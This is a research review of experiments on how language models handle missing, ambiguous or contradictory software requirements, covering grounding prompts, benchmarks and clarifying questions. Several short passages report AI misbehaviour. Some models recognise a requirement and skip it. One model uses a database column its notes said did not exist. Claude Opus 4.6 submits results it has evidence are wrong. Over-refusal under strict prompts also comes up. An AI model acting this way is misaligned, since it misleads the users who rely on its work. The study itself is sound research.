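Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of agreement in *TestJack*, an audit of coding benchmarks, to decide whether the prompt or the solutions are at fault. When a prompt implies a requirement without stating it, they count the models that skip it, meaning those for which most otherwise passing solutions fail a test for it. They fault the prompt if more than half of the models skip the requirement, and the solutions otherwise. By this rule, most of the violations in the 25 shared exercises would count against the descriptions,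 although two models are too few for a meaningful vote. Yao and colleagues also warn that models can share a misreading, or can recognise a requirement and skip it because training doesn't reward untested behaviour.

*Relic* (2026) proposes that in ordinary benchmarks, "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the public description requires support for JSON files, a hidden test may use a JSON file the model has never seen, but it should not require support for YAML. An experiment on assumptions has to break this principle because it studies what a model does when a requirement is missing.

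The failure rate depends heavily on which requirements the experimenter removes. Removing only rules like the order of prime factors would push the rate towards zero, and removing only rules like the reversed string would push it towards 100%. In DevIntent, a single annotator decided what behaviour was intended, so the paper presents its rate as a relative measure. The 54.5% does not estimate how often the model misjudges what real developers want.

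### Room to report a choice

Haing and colleagues told the models to return only the function, which left little room to report a choice. A comment in the code could have mentioned the order of the list, but the tests would have ignored it. The experiment therefore measures wrong guesses but does not show whether the models would have reported them in an ordinary conversation.

*Incomplete software requirements and assumptions made by software engineers* (2009) reports that the form of an answer also significantly affected how many explicit assumptions engineers made. In the experiment, 251 engineers from eight companies responded to an incomplete requirement with source code, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or a prototype. If the same holds for models, an instruction to return only code could change how many assumptions they report, even if they notice the same ones.

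Engineers without a computing education made more explicit assumptions on average than computing graduates, and the number of explicit assumptions was also significantly related to experience. Computing graduates may have made fewer because people trained in a field stop noticing its conventions, though the experiment did not test this.

These results do not show that people guess better than models, because the experiment counted only the assumptions that engineers stated, not those they made without noticing. A direct comparison would require giving engineers the same 49 shortened descriptions and running the same hidden tests on their code.

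### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) covered far more exercises and also tested other kinds of flaw. The team had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each problem description in HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974 problems), another set of short Python exercises. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites and judged 85% natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw. The team corrected the rest by hand.

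Seven models then wrote one program per description, and a program counted as correct if it passed the original tests. The table shows the share of correct programs for two of the stronger models.

| Model and exercises | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
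| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

Most of the wrong programs still ran, so a developer who checked only that the code ran would have missed them. With incomplete HumanEval descriptions, 98% of GPT-4's programs finished without an error, but 53.7% ran and gave a wrong result, up from 24.4% with the original descriptions.

The models were also poor at recognising flawed descriptions. Larbi and colleagues asked them to classify 300 original and 300 rewritten descriptions as clear or unclear. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and some models scored slightly below 0. Ambiguous descriptions were the hardest for almost every model to identify.

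The drop in correct programs is harder to interpret, because the tests never changed. One MBPP exercise is to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit (one binary digit). The incomplete version is to check only whether they differ, which is a clear request for a different program. A model that writes that program fails the original tests without having made a risky guess.

This problem is worse in the contradictory versions. In one, the function should return the length of a string as text, without using Python's built-in length function. This is odd but possible, and a program that does it fails tests that expect a number. To pass, a model would often have to ignore the added requirement. The scores below 10% therefore reflect models following the new wording as well as being confused by it.

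Memorisation may explain another part of the drop. These exercises have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training, and new wording makes a memorised answer harder to retrieve. Memorisation could also have lowered violation rates in DevIntent, because a model that recognised a shortened exercise could have supplied the missing requirement from the published version.

### What models supply by default

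In programming exercises, a model can rely on few conventions beyond those of the language. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied requirements closer to those of a commercial product, although the models produced text rather than software. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, each with 20 requirements that human annotators had judged important, such as opening with a summary or warning travellers about the weather. The researchers wrote prompts that contained ten of the 20 and checked the output for all of them, using scripts or a language model whose judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

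The models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, often met requirements they had not been given. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unspecified requirement in at least 98% of outputs, the paper's threshold for almost perfect performance. The average rate at which they met unspecified requirements was higher, since the 41.1% counts only the cases above that threshold. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%.

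The models met 70.7% of unspecified formatting requirements at the 98% level, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only to some inputs. The weather warning is conditional, as are the reversed string and the changing sort direction in the programming exercises. A model can follow a formatting rule out of general habit, but the person who wants a special case usually has to specify it.

Conditional requirements are also the easiest to overlook when checking the output. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must inspect to discover a missing requirement. If each output has a probability *q* of showing a violation that the developer notices, then finding one with probability *p* takes

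*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

outputs. Suppose a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time. Even if the developer notices every violation, *q* is only 0.1, and a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. Few people read that many before accepting a result.

Defaults are also unstable. Underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, 5.9% of unspecified requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for specified ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. If a developer had relied on that behavior without specifying it, nothing in the prompt would have explained the change. The same could happen to software if a team regenerates a component using a newer model with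 different defaults.

Writing down every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models followed single requirements 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Still, this drop is a reason a developer might deliberately leave out requirements that a model reliably meets without being told, provided that somebody keeps checking that it meets them.

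### Larger tasks and newer models

A short function gives a model nowhere to look for a missing detail, whereas an agent working in a real project can read files and run the program. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from longer tasks for agents, including software repairs and office work. They ran each altered task several times and sorted it by the results:

- benign, if the agents succeeded every time and reached the same end state;
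- divergent, if the agents succeeded only sometimes or reached different end states;
- outcome-critical, if they always failed;
- a new task, if they always reached the same "wrong" result and that result satisfied the altered request.

The last category deals with a weakness of the smaller experiments, which is that removing a requirement can leave a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has done what it was asked to do. Pu and colleagues discard such cases, and would probably have discarded the reversed string example too.

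On 100 altered tasks that required outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% at least once in three attempts, compared with 100% of the originals. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 42%. Much of the drop is due to how the researchers selected the tasks. They chose originals that these models could solve, and half of the altered versions they chose were ones that agents had failed in every trial. In a set of software repairs with fewer outcome-critical cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 96% to 79%.

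The paper also found that vague wording can do more harm than deleting a detail. A phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a wrong choice confidently, while omitting the detail entirely sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

Some omissions seem to have little effect. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, took 65 real bug reports and removed one kind of information at a time. Removing the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug had no significant effect on three models, although the margin of error does not rule out a moderate one. Removing suggested fixes lowered the odds of a successful repair by 35%, and removing both suggested fixes and pointers to the faulty code lowered them by 58%. The agents still had the rest of the report and the project, from which they could often work out what should happen. A suggested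 fix also helps with the work more than it states a requirement, so removing it is a slightly different test from leaving out a requirement.

Removing the whole description has a much larger effect. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to find and fix bugs in interactive software. They passed 35.0–51.5% of the tasks without a description of the bug and about 96% with one. The benchmark tests finding faults rather than guessing what someone wants, but the results show that the models could usually fix the bugs once they knew what was wrong.

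Newer models have replaced most of those used in the removal experiments. The closest evidence on late-2026 models comes from studies of gaps that benchmark authors left by accident. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines hidden tests that call a new function by a name missing from the task description. One task is to add a way to detect a computer's language settings, and its tests call a function named `get_best_parsable_locale` in a particular new file, so a model can implement the right behaviour under another name and still fail.

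The researchers gave models the missing names, locations and calling conventions for 68 such tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of larger changes to real projects. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 55.9% to 73.5%. Supplying only the names brought no improvement. Each task was attempted only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, even a stronger model evidently cannot recover every arbitrary choice from context. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro but withdrew its support in July 2026 after finding underspecified prompts and overly restrictive tests.

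Estimates of how common such gaps are vary with the definition. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, which found that 10% lacked information a solution needed, such as a required name or an exact string. Yao and colleagues found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with every task written from scratch. Both figures describe tasks that people prepared for testing, so they are weak evidence about everyday requests, which may be much less careful.

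The same audit shows that stating a requirement does not guarantee that a model will meet it. Among 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests, from models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. The auditors separated these failures from cases where they blamed the prompt. In one such case, from DeepSWE, a program accepts an output format and a file path separated by a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The prompt does not make clear how to treat a path that itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles such paths and many of the models' solutions do not, but none of the official tests includes one.

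## Experiments on instructions to stay grounded

In the removal experiments, the models had to guess, and nobody told them not to. Many developers try to prevent guessing with an instruction such as "use only the supplied document". Researchers have found that strict wording makes models invent less, although it also has drawbacks. Most of their tests used questions, which a model can decline to answer, whereas a program does something whether or not the design covers the case.

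### Instructions in use

The first four instructions in this table come from Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The fifth, from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, is meant for work on code.

| Instruction | What the model has to do | What it should do about a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the supplied documents | Set aside its general knowledge | Not specified |
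| Quote first | Copy out the relevant passages word for word, then work only from those | Report that it found no relevant quotes |
| Check each claim afterwards | Find a supporting quote for every claim in its draft | Delete the claim and leave empty brackets in its place |
| Say "I don't know" | Admit when it is unsure or the document lacks the information | Decline to assess the point |
| Open the file first | Read a file before making claims about it | Look |

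Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a version of the first instruction that describes the model as a "strictly grounded assistant" limited to the information in the prompt. The guide warns that Gemini may fall back on its training data if the prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed. In such cases, Google recommends also telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session.

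A model can check an assumption about fact by opening a file, but it can check an assumption about intent this way only if somebody recorded the decision there. Anthropic's wording also exempts claims the model is "certain" about, which is a weak point because *HACK* found that models were highly certain of some of their errors even when they knew the right answer.

### When the design describes an unusual process

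*Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict instruction on a task close to software design. Ten language models drew process models, which are diagrams of the order in which a business carries out its steps. The test used four procedures, for sales orders, bookings, complaints and internal audits, each with 8 to 24 steps. Every procedure also had two altered versions. One reversed the order of the steps, and the other kept the shape of the diagram but shuffled the step names.

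The models worked from either a written description or a summary of an event log, which is a computer record of the steps that took place. They also received the full list of step names, so differences in wording could not affect the result.

In the reversed sales procedure, the company may begin by sending the customer an order confirmation. It then records and places the order, provides a quote and helps the customer choose a product, or skips all of this. Next, staff answer the customer's questions and collect information at the same time, and the customer's inquiry arrives last.

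From this description, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a diagram closer to the usual sales process, which starts with the inquiry, than to the reversed one. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, based on which steps can follow which, the diagram scored 0.44 against the usual process and 0.08 against the reversed one. The same model reproduced the usual process perfectly from its ordinary description, so a lack of skill does not explain the result.

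The researchers then added an instruction to ignore background knowledge and rely fully on the input. The scores changed to 0.08 for the usual process and 0.40 for the reversed one. The new diagram was correctly closer to the reversed process, but it was still far from accurate.

Kourani and colleagues counted a diagram as a clear case of hallucination when the model was given an altered version of a procedure but its diagram most resembled the usual one. Ten models, four procedures and two alterations give 80 diagrams for each type of input. The strict instruction reduced the clear cases from 27 to 13 with written descriptions and from 20 to 10 with event logs. The logs probably left less room for interpretation than prose did, but models given logs still sometimes drew the usual procedure.

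The drop in clear cases somewhat overstates the improvement, because the count leaves out diagrams that score below 0.1 against all three versions. Kimi K2 first drew the usual process exactly when given the reversed sales log. Under the strict instruction, its diagram scored 0.03 against each of the usual, reversed and shuffled processes, so the case was no longer counted even though the model still hadn't drawn the process in the log.

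The instruction did little harm when the description was ordinary. Average similarity to the usual process across the ten models was 0.54 with the standard prompt and 0.56 with the strict one. Individual models changed much more, with Qwen3 falling from 0.73 to 0.46 and Kimi K2 rising from 0.46 to 0.75. Each of these figures is based on only four diagrams, so some of the change may be chance.

The altered procedures are a severe test. No real company confirms an order before the customer has asked about it, and a human analyst reading such a description would suspect a mistake. Real designs usually depart from convention in smaller ways, for example by taking payment before checking stock. We can't tell from this experiment whether a model would accept a small departure more readily because it is plausible, or miss it more easily because so much else is normal.

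These errors also differ from unstated assumptions. Wu's third condition requires all the alternatives to fit the request, but the usual sales process contradicts the reversed description. The study is good evidence that an instruction can make a model follow more of what a design contains. It doesn't show what the instruction does when a design leaves something out, because the descriptions covered the whole procedure.

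### What strict wording costs

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested an instruction of this kind on 959 multiple-choice questions. One asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. The options include the right answer, $5.15, two other amounts and "insufficient information". The researchers could supply three different statements with the question:

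- a correct statement, that the wage was $4.25 on that date;
- a true statement about another case, that it was $5.15 a year later;
- a false statement, that it was $5.15 on the date in question.

The models received each statement alone, and also the correct statement paired with each of the misleading ones. Under the strict instruction, they had to use only evidence that applied to the exact case, without correcting it from outside knowledge, and choose "insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or conflicting. The right response under this instruction therefore depends on the statements supplied and is not always the true answer.

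| Statements supplied | Response the instruction requires | Ordinary prompt | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| About another case | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct, and about another case | Correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct and false | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The percentages show how often six open-weight models gave the required response. The first row covers all the questions, and the other rows cover only those that a model had answered correctly without any statement.

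In that row, abstention rose from 12% to 78%, as intended. Wrong answers fell from 31% to 15%, but correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. Under the exam rule, if a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the strict instruction scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 3.1 points. However, the selection of questions exaggerates the drop in correct answers, because the models could answer all of these questions from memory, compared with only 48% of the whole set. On the rest, abstaining would have given up fewer correct answers.

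The loss in the first row comes mostly from wrong answers rather than over-refusal. When the models had only the correct statement, wrong answers rose from 1.2% to 7.9%, while abstention rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Two of the smaller models account for most of the increase in wrong answers. Qwen3-8B fell to 78% correct and Qwen3-14B to 81%, while the other four stayed at 93% or above. The length of the instruction and its several conditions may have caused these errors. Wang and colleagues changed several requirements at once, so they can't say which one caused the loss, and they did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason before answering.

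The same wording also affected models very differently. When the correct and false statements appeared together, Gemma-3-12B abstained 99% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 7%. A developer who copies an instruction from a guide can't assume it will work on another model.

The instruction depends on the model recognising which evidence applies, and the models often failed to do this. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, they judged the statement about another case to be inapplicable only 62% of the time, even though it explicitly gave its date, place or subject. With the ordinary prompt, they still chose the misleading answer on 20% of the questions where they had judged correctly. In software, documentation for the wrong version of a library could mislead a model in a similar way, since it can be entirely accurate but not apply to the version in use.

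Over-refusal did appear in a much smaller test, reported in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026). The test gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, only ten of which had enough evidence for an answer. An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient reduced unsupported answers from 30–50% to 0–6%, but two of the models also declined one of the ten answerable questions. One question is too few to estimate a rate, but over-refusal is the error to check for when a strict prompt seems to have eliminated unsupported answers.

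### The missing-facts result

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports a larger effect. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, answered 125 questions about facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. A strict prompt required them to answer "using only the provided facts", while a different prompt let them use their own knowledge. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. With no facts supplied, the models scored 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.299 with the other.

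The eightfold drop in score largely reflects compliance with the instruction, because a model that has no facts and must use only the facts provided should decline to answer. Canedo warns that the figure describes an evaluation with an empty set of facts, not a working system that retrieves evidence before it answers. With the right facts in the prompt, the strict wording scored 0.579.

The warning follows from a mistake in Canedo's first analysis, which compared models that had facts and the strict prompt with models that had neither. Supplying the facts seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on questions that required a chain of three facts and by 0.338 on those that required four. But the strict wording had stopped the first group from using its memory, while the second group used it freely. When both groups had the strict wording, the facts raised the score by 0.268 on the three-fact questions.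 On the four-fact questions, the difference was positive but too uncertain to count as a benefit. Canedo retracted the first finding.

The experiment could not measure how much strict wording lowers the score when the supplied facts are correct, which would be more useful for a developer to know. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, while the looser one allowed ordinary prose, and the scoring program read the two formats differently. With a backup method for reading prose, strict wording appeared to lower the score by 0.045. Without that method, it appeared to raise the score by 0.039 on the same responses. Both results were statistically significant, so Canedo reports neither as the effect of strict wording.

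The study did test something close to "quote first", by making the models list their evidence before answering. The share of their citations that matched the supplied facts rose by 0.028, while the F1 score for their answers fell by 0.021. Both changes are small. This also isn't quite a fair test of Anthropic's advice, which is for documents of more than 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words). Canedo's models usually had 50 short facts, and extracting quotes helps little with a text that short.

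### A program has no blank answer

None of these experiments asked for a working program, and writing a program is very different from answering a question. Anthropic's instruction to delete unsupported claims uses a press release as its example. If the model removes a claim about a product, the rest is still a press release, and the empty brackets show the editor where the claim is missing.

When a model deletes an unsupported guess, the requirements still have a gap, and the software still does something in that case. Suppose a requirements document for a login system doesn't mention how long a session should last. If the model deletes its line about expiry, sessions never expire, which is also a choice and possibly a worse one. Similarly, if the model removes its guess about what a Python function should return when no pair of numbers adds up to the target, the function returns the null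 value `None`, as Python functions do when they reach their end without returning anything.

"Use only the specification" is also impossible to follow literally. A requirements document doesn't explain Python, web protocols or how to search a list, so the model has to use general knowledge to write any code. A developer who gives this instruction presumably means that the model should take its goals from the document and its techniques from anywhere. Goals and techniques overlap, though. Choosing MD5 over bcrypt for stored passwords looks like a matter of technique, but it was the most dangerous assumption in Wu's login example.

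A model that followed the strict instruction perfectly would repeat the false wage in MisleadQA every time. Similarly, if a design wrongly says that a library returns times in UTC, a model that isn't allowed to correct the design will build the error into the program. The design is therefore a reasonable authority on what the client wants, but a poor one on how existing code behaves. The instruction to open the file is better for existing code, provided the model is allowed to report what it finds even when that contradicts the design.

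So an instruction for building software has to specify both what the model may rely on and what it should do when the design leaves something out. The model can stop and ask, or follow how the rest of the project handles the same matter. It can make the program raise an error when it reaches the unsettled case, which is still a choice but one that somebody is likely to notice. It can also choose a value, record the choice and carry on.

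Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) recommends the last of these for long tasks. Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, has the model keep a file of implementation notes. If an edge case forces it to depart from the plan, it should "pick the conservative option, log it under 'Deviations', and keep going". The advice comes from experience, and Shihipar gives no measurements of how well it works.

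The advice seems sound, but its wording covers only deviations from the plan. If the plan never mentions session length, a model that picks 30 days has not deviated from it and could reasonably leave the choice out of the log. An instruction aimed at unstated assumptions would also have to cover choices the plan does not settle. "Conservative" is also open to interpretation. A short session is the cautious choice for security, but in an existing product the cautious choice may be whatever customers already have. No wording helps if the model doesn't notice that it has made a choice, which is also a problem when prompting for a list of assumptions.

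Companies' default advice on handling gaps in a request varies, even within one company. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite settings for unclear requests. In one, the model infers the most useful action and proceeds, using its tools to find missing details. In the other, it researches and recommends, but changes nothing until the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has sample wording that favours proceeding over asking for clarification when a request is clear enough to attempt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to specify when an important ambiguity should lead to a question. The newer GPT-6 Astra asks more readily, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* warns that the model may stop where the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions. A prompt without instructions on gaps may therefore lead one version of a model to ask a question and another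 to guess without telling the user.

Product settings can also unintentionally discourage a model from recording its assumptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to have standing instructions to write no comments by default and to create no planning or decision documents unless the user asked. These rules prevented clutter, but they left the closing message to the user as the main place to note a choice. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has since removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The model must now match the commenting style of the surrounding code, so whether it notes a choice in a comment may depend on how earlier programmers wrote theirs.

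That is a reason to keep an instruction about gaps short. OpenAI also found that leaner prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests, and it warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can lead to needless requests for approval. Neither company's result shows that a brief instruction to record unsettled choices would be harmful or redundant. An evaluation that scores only the finished code would not measure the benefit of such a record.

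The same problem would arise in a direct comparison between "use only the specification" and "mark what the specification does not settle". Researchers could test both instructions on the shortened exercises from DevIntent, but the hidden tests would not score the marks. The researchers would also have to check whether the model marked the removed requirement, and how many trivial choices a developer would have to read through to find it.

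## Experiments that let the model ask first

These experiments measure how much it helps to let a model ask about missing requirements instead of guessing. As in the removal experiments, researchers give the model an incomplete version of a task whose full requirements they know. They also give it a client to question, usually another language model that has the full requirements. They run hidden tests on the finished software and separately score the model's questions or what it learned from them. Both scores matter because a model can ask good questions and still build the wrong thing, or ask nothing and guess right.

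### Freelance jobs with a simulated client

*SWE-Clar*, released in October 2026, comes closest to a commercial project. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from the original requests and the messages between clients and freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

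The model under test plays the freelancer. It receives the incomplete request and a folder of files, which it can inspect, and it may ask any number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. It answers focused questions fully, but if the freelancer asks for the entire specification, it asks which part to discuss first. A supervisor, also GPT-5.6 Luna, checks each reply before the freelancer sees it.

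When the model chooses to stop asking questions, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. In one, the model builds the software without further contact, and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the software should do. There are 512 of these questions across the 100 tasks, and a correct answer earns one point, a partial answer half a point and a wrong answer nothing. If the model did both in one run, a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could alert it to a rule it had missed.

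| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. Helping to write the tests and reference programs might also have given GPT-6 Astra a slight advantage, but it still failed a third of the tasks.

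To measure what the questions contributed, the researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client contact, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. Questioning therefore closed 43 points of the 69-point gap between no contact and complete requirements, or 62.3%. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39%, and 71% under the same conditions, so questioning closed 51.5% of its gap. Both models failed some tasks even with complete requirements, which shows that building the software was hard in itself.

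The 6% understates how well Luna guessed, because a task has about five requirements and missing one fails the whole task. Luna's software met 37.5% of the individual requirements with no contact and 82.7% after the questions.

All of the models stopped asking questions early, although nothing forced them to. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed between 33.6% and 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The models could infer some of the remaining requirements from the files but had to guess the rest. The instructions for the building run were to choose something reasonable wherever the material gave no answer, so these projects probably still contained many assumptions about intent. The tests did not score whether the models reported those assumptions.

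### A right answer and a wrong program

Each requirement in SWE-Clar has both a question and acceptance tests, so the researchers could compare what a model explained with what it built. For 31 to 40 of the 512 requirements (6.1–7.8%), depending on the model, the answer was correct but the software failed the tests.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error if the historical data was malformed, but return empty results if the data was valid and empty. However, its program began by converting any input into a list. An empty dictionary, which should have caused an error because it is the wrong type, became an empty list, so the program returned empty results.

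The run that wrote this program had access to the same conversation as the run that gave the right answer. But nobody asked the building run about malformed data, so it had to apply the rule unprompted while writing a routine line of code. Hu and colleagues similarly saw models answer separate questions about the relevant facts correctly but still get the combined question wrong. Asking the client more questions would not have prevented Luna's error, but testing the program with an empty dictionary would have caught it. Luna's own answer contained enough information to write that test.

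A model can also explain a requirement wrongly but build it correctly. Luna's answer about a search filter left out what should happen when nothing matches, but its software handled that case properly. Across the models, the software passed the tests for 86–91% of the requirements the model had explained correctly and 34–68% of those it had explained wrongly. A developer who quizzes a model before it builds will therefore catch some misunderstandings, but the program may still have errors even if the answers are good.

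For 2.8–6.4% of the disclosed requirements, the model's answer was wrong even though the client had fully disclosed the rule. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the client had presented the information, but the model wrongly accepted it as understood.

### Noticing that something is missing

The models in SWE-Clar had explicit instructions to look for gaps and ask about them. A developer who types a request into a coding tool may give no such instruction. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether models can tell when they need to ask. They took 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection that people had checked for completeness, and had GPT-4o shorten each one into a vague summary. Each model then received either a full report or a summary, along with one of three instructions:

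- neutral, which allowed questions if anything was unclear;
- moderate, which told the model to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding;
- strong, which described asking questions as critical to success.

The table gives the percentage of summaries, then of full reports, on which each model asked a question. A perfect model would score 100 / 0.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
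|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at telling summaries from complete reports, and was most accurate under the strongest wording. Claude Haiku 3.5 also improved with encouragement, but still asked about only a third of the summaries. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, including reports that were already complete. DeepSeek asked less the more the prompt encouraged it, and Qwen never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the same wording had very different effects on different models, as strict grounding instructions did. The count covers only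 the first three turns, so it misses any model that explored for longer before asking.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, to see how they used the answers. After questioning a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full reports, while Llama fixed 54% as many as it did with them. Llama tended to ask general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little. Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked about what it could not find. It needed about four questions per report to learn roughly as much as Qwen did with six.

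Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost identical amounts of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku fixed 26.8%. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer, and then searched the project for the file anyway.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 150 software tasks and 150 database queries so that each contained several "blockers", 1,131 in all. These are gaps that, unlike those in a vague summary, become apparent only during the work. In 42% of them, a value was missing, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that named schools in the south.

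The model could ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. If a question targeted a blocker, the colleague returned the stored answer; otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of questions that hit a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolved. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so asking about everything lowers the score. For example, a model that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

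These are the results on the software tasks. The first two columns give the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% |
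| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% |

Opus 4.6 did better on the database queries, solving 39.3% with 61.2% recall, but it solved 90.7% when it had full information. The newer GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the queries when it had to ask.

The design explains part of the collapse. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and they rejected any blocker that a common default, such as three retries after a failure, could settle. A model must therefore resolve every blocker to pass, and moderate recall isn't enough. If a model independently resolved each of four blockers 61% of the time, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. The benchmark is a good test of whether models recognise a gap they can't safely fill, but its pass rates don't predict how often ordinary requests go wrong.

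When GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions", it used a column called `economic_resilience`, although the supplied notes stated that the database had no such column. This was an assumption about fact that reading the notes properly would have settled. Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem without acting on it. In 8 of the 20 query failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it, although it could have asked for help.

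Models did far better in SWE-Clar than in HiL-Bench, but SWE-Clar told models to ask, used newer models, and did not select requirements for being impossible to guess. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction to ask would show how much of the difference comes from the instruction.

### How many questions, and when

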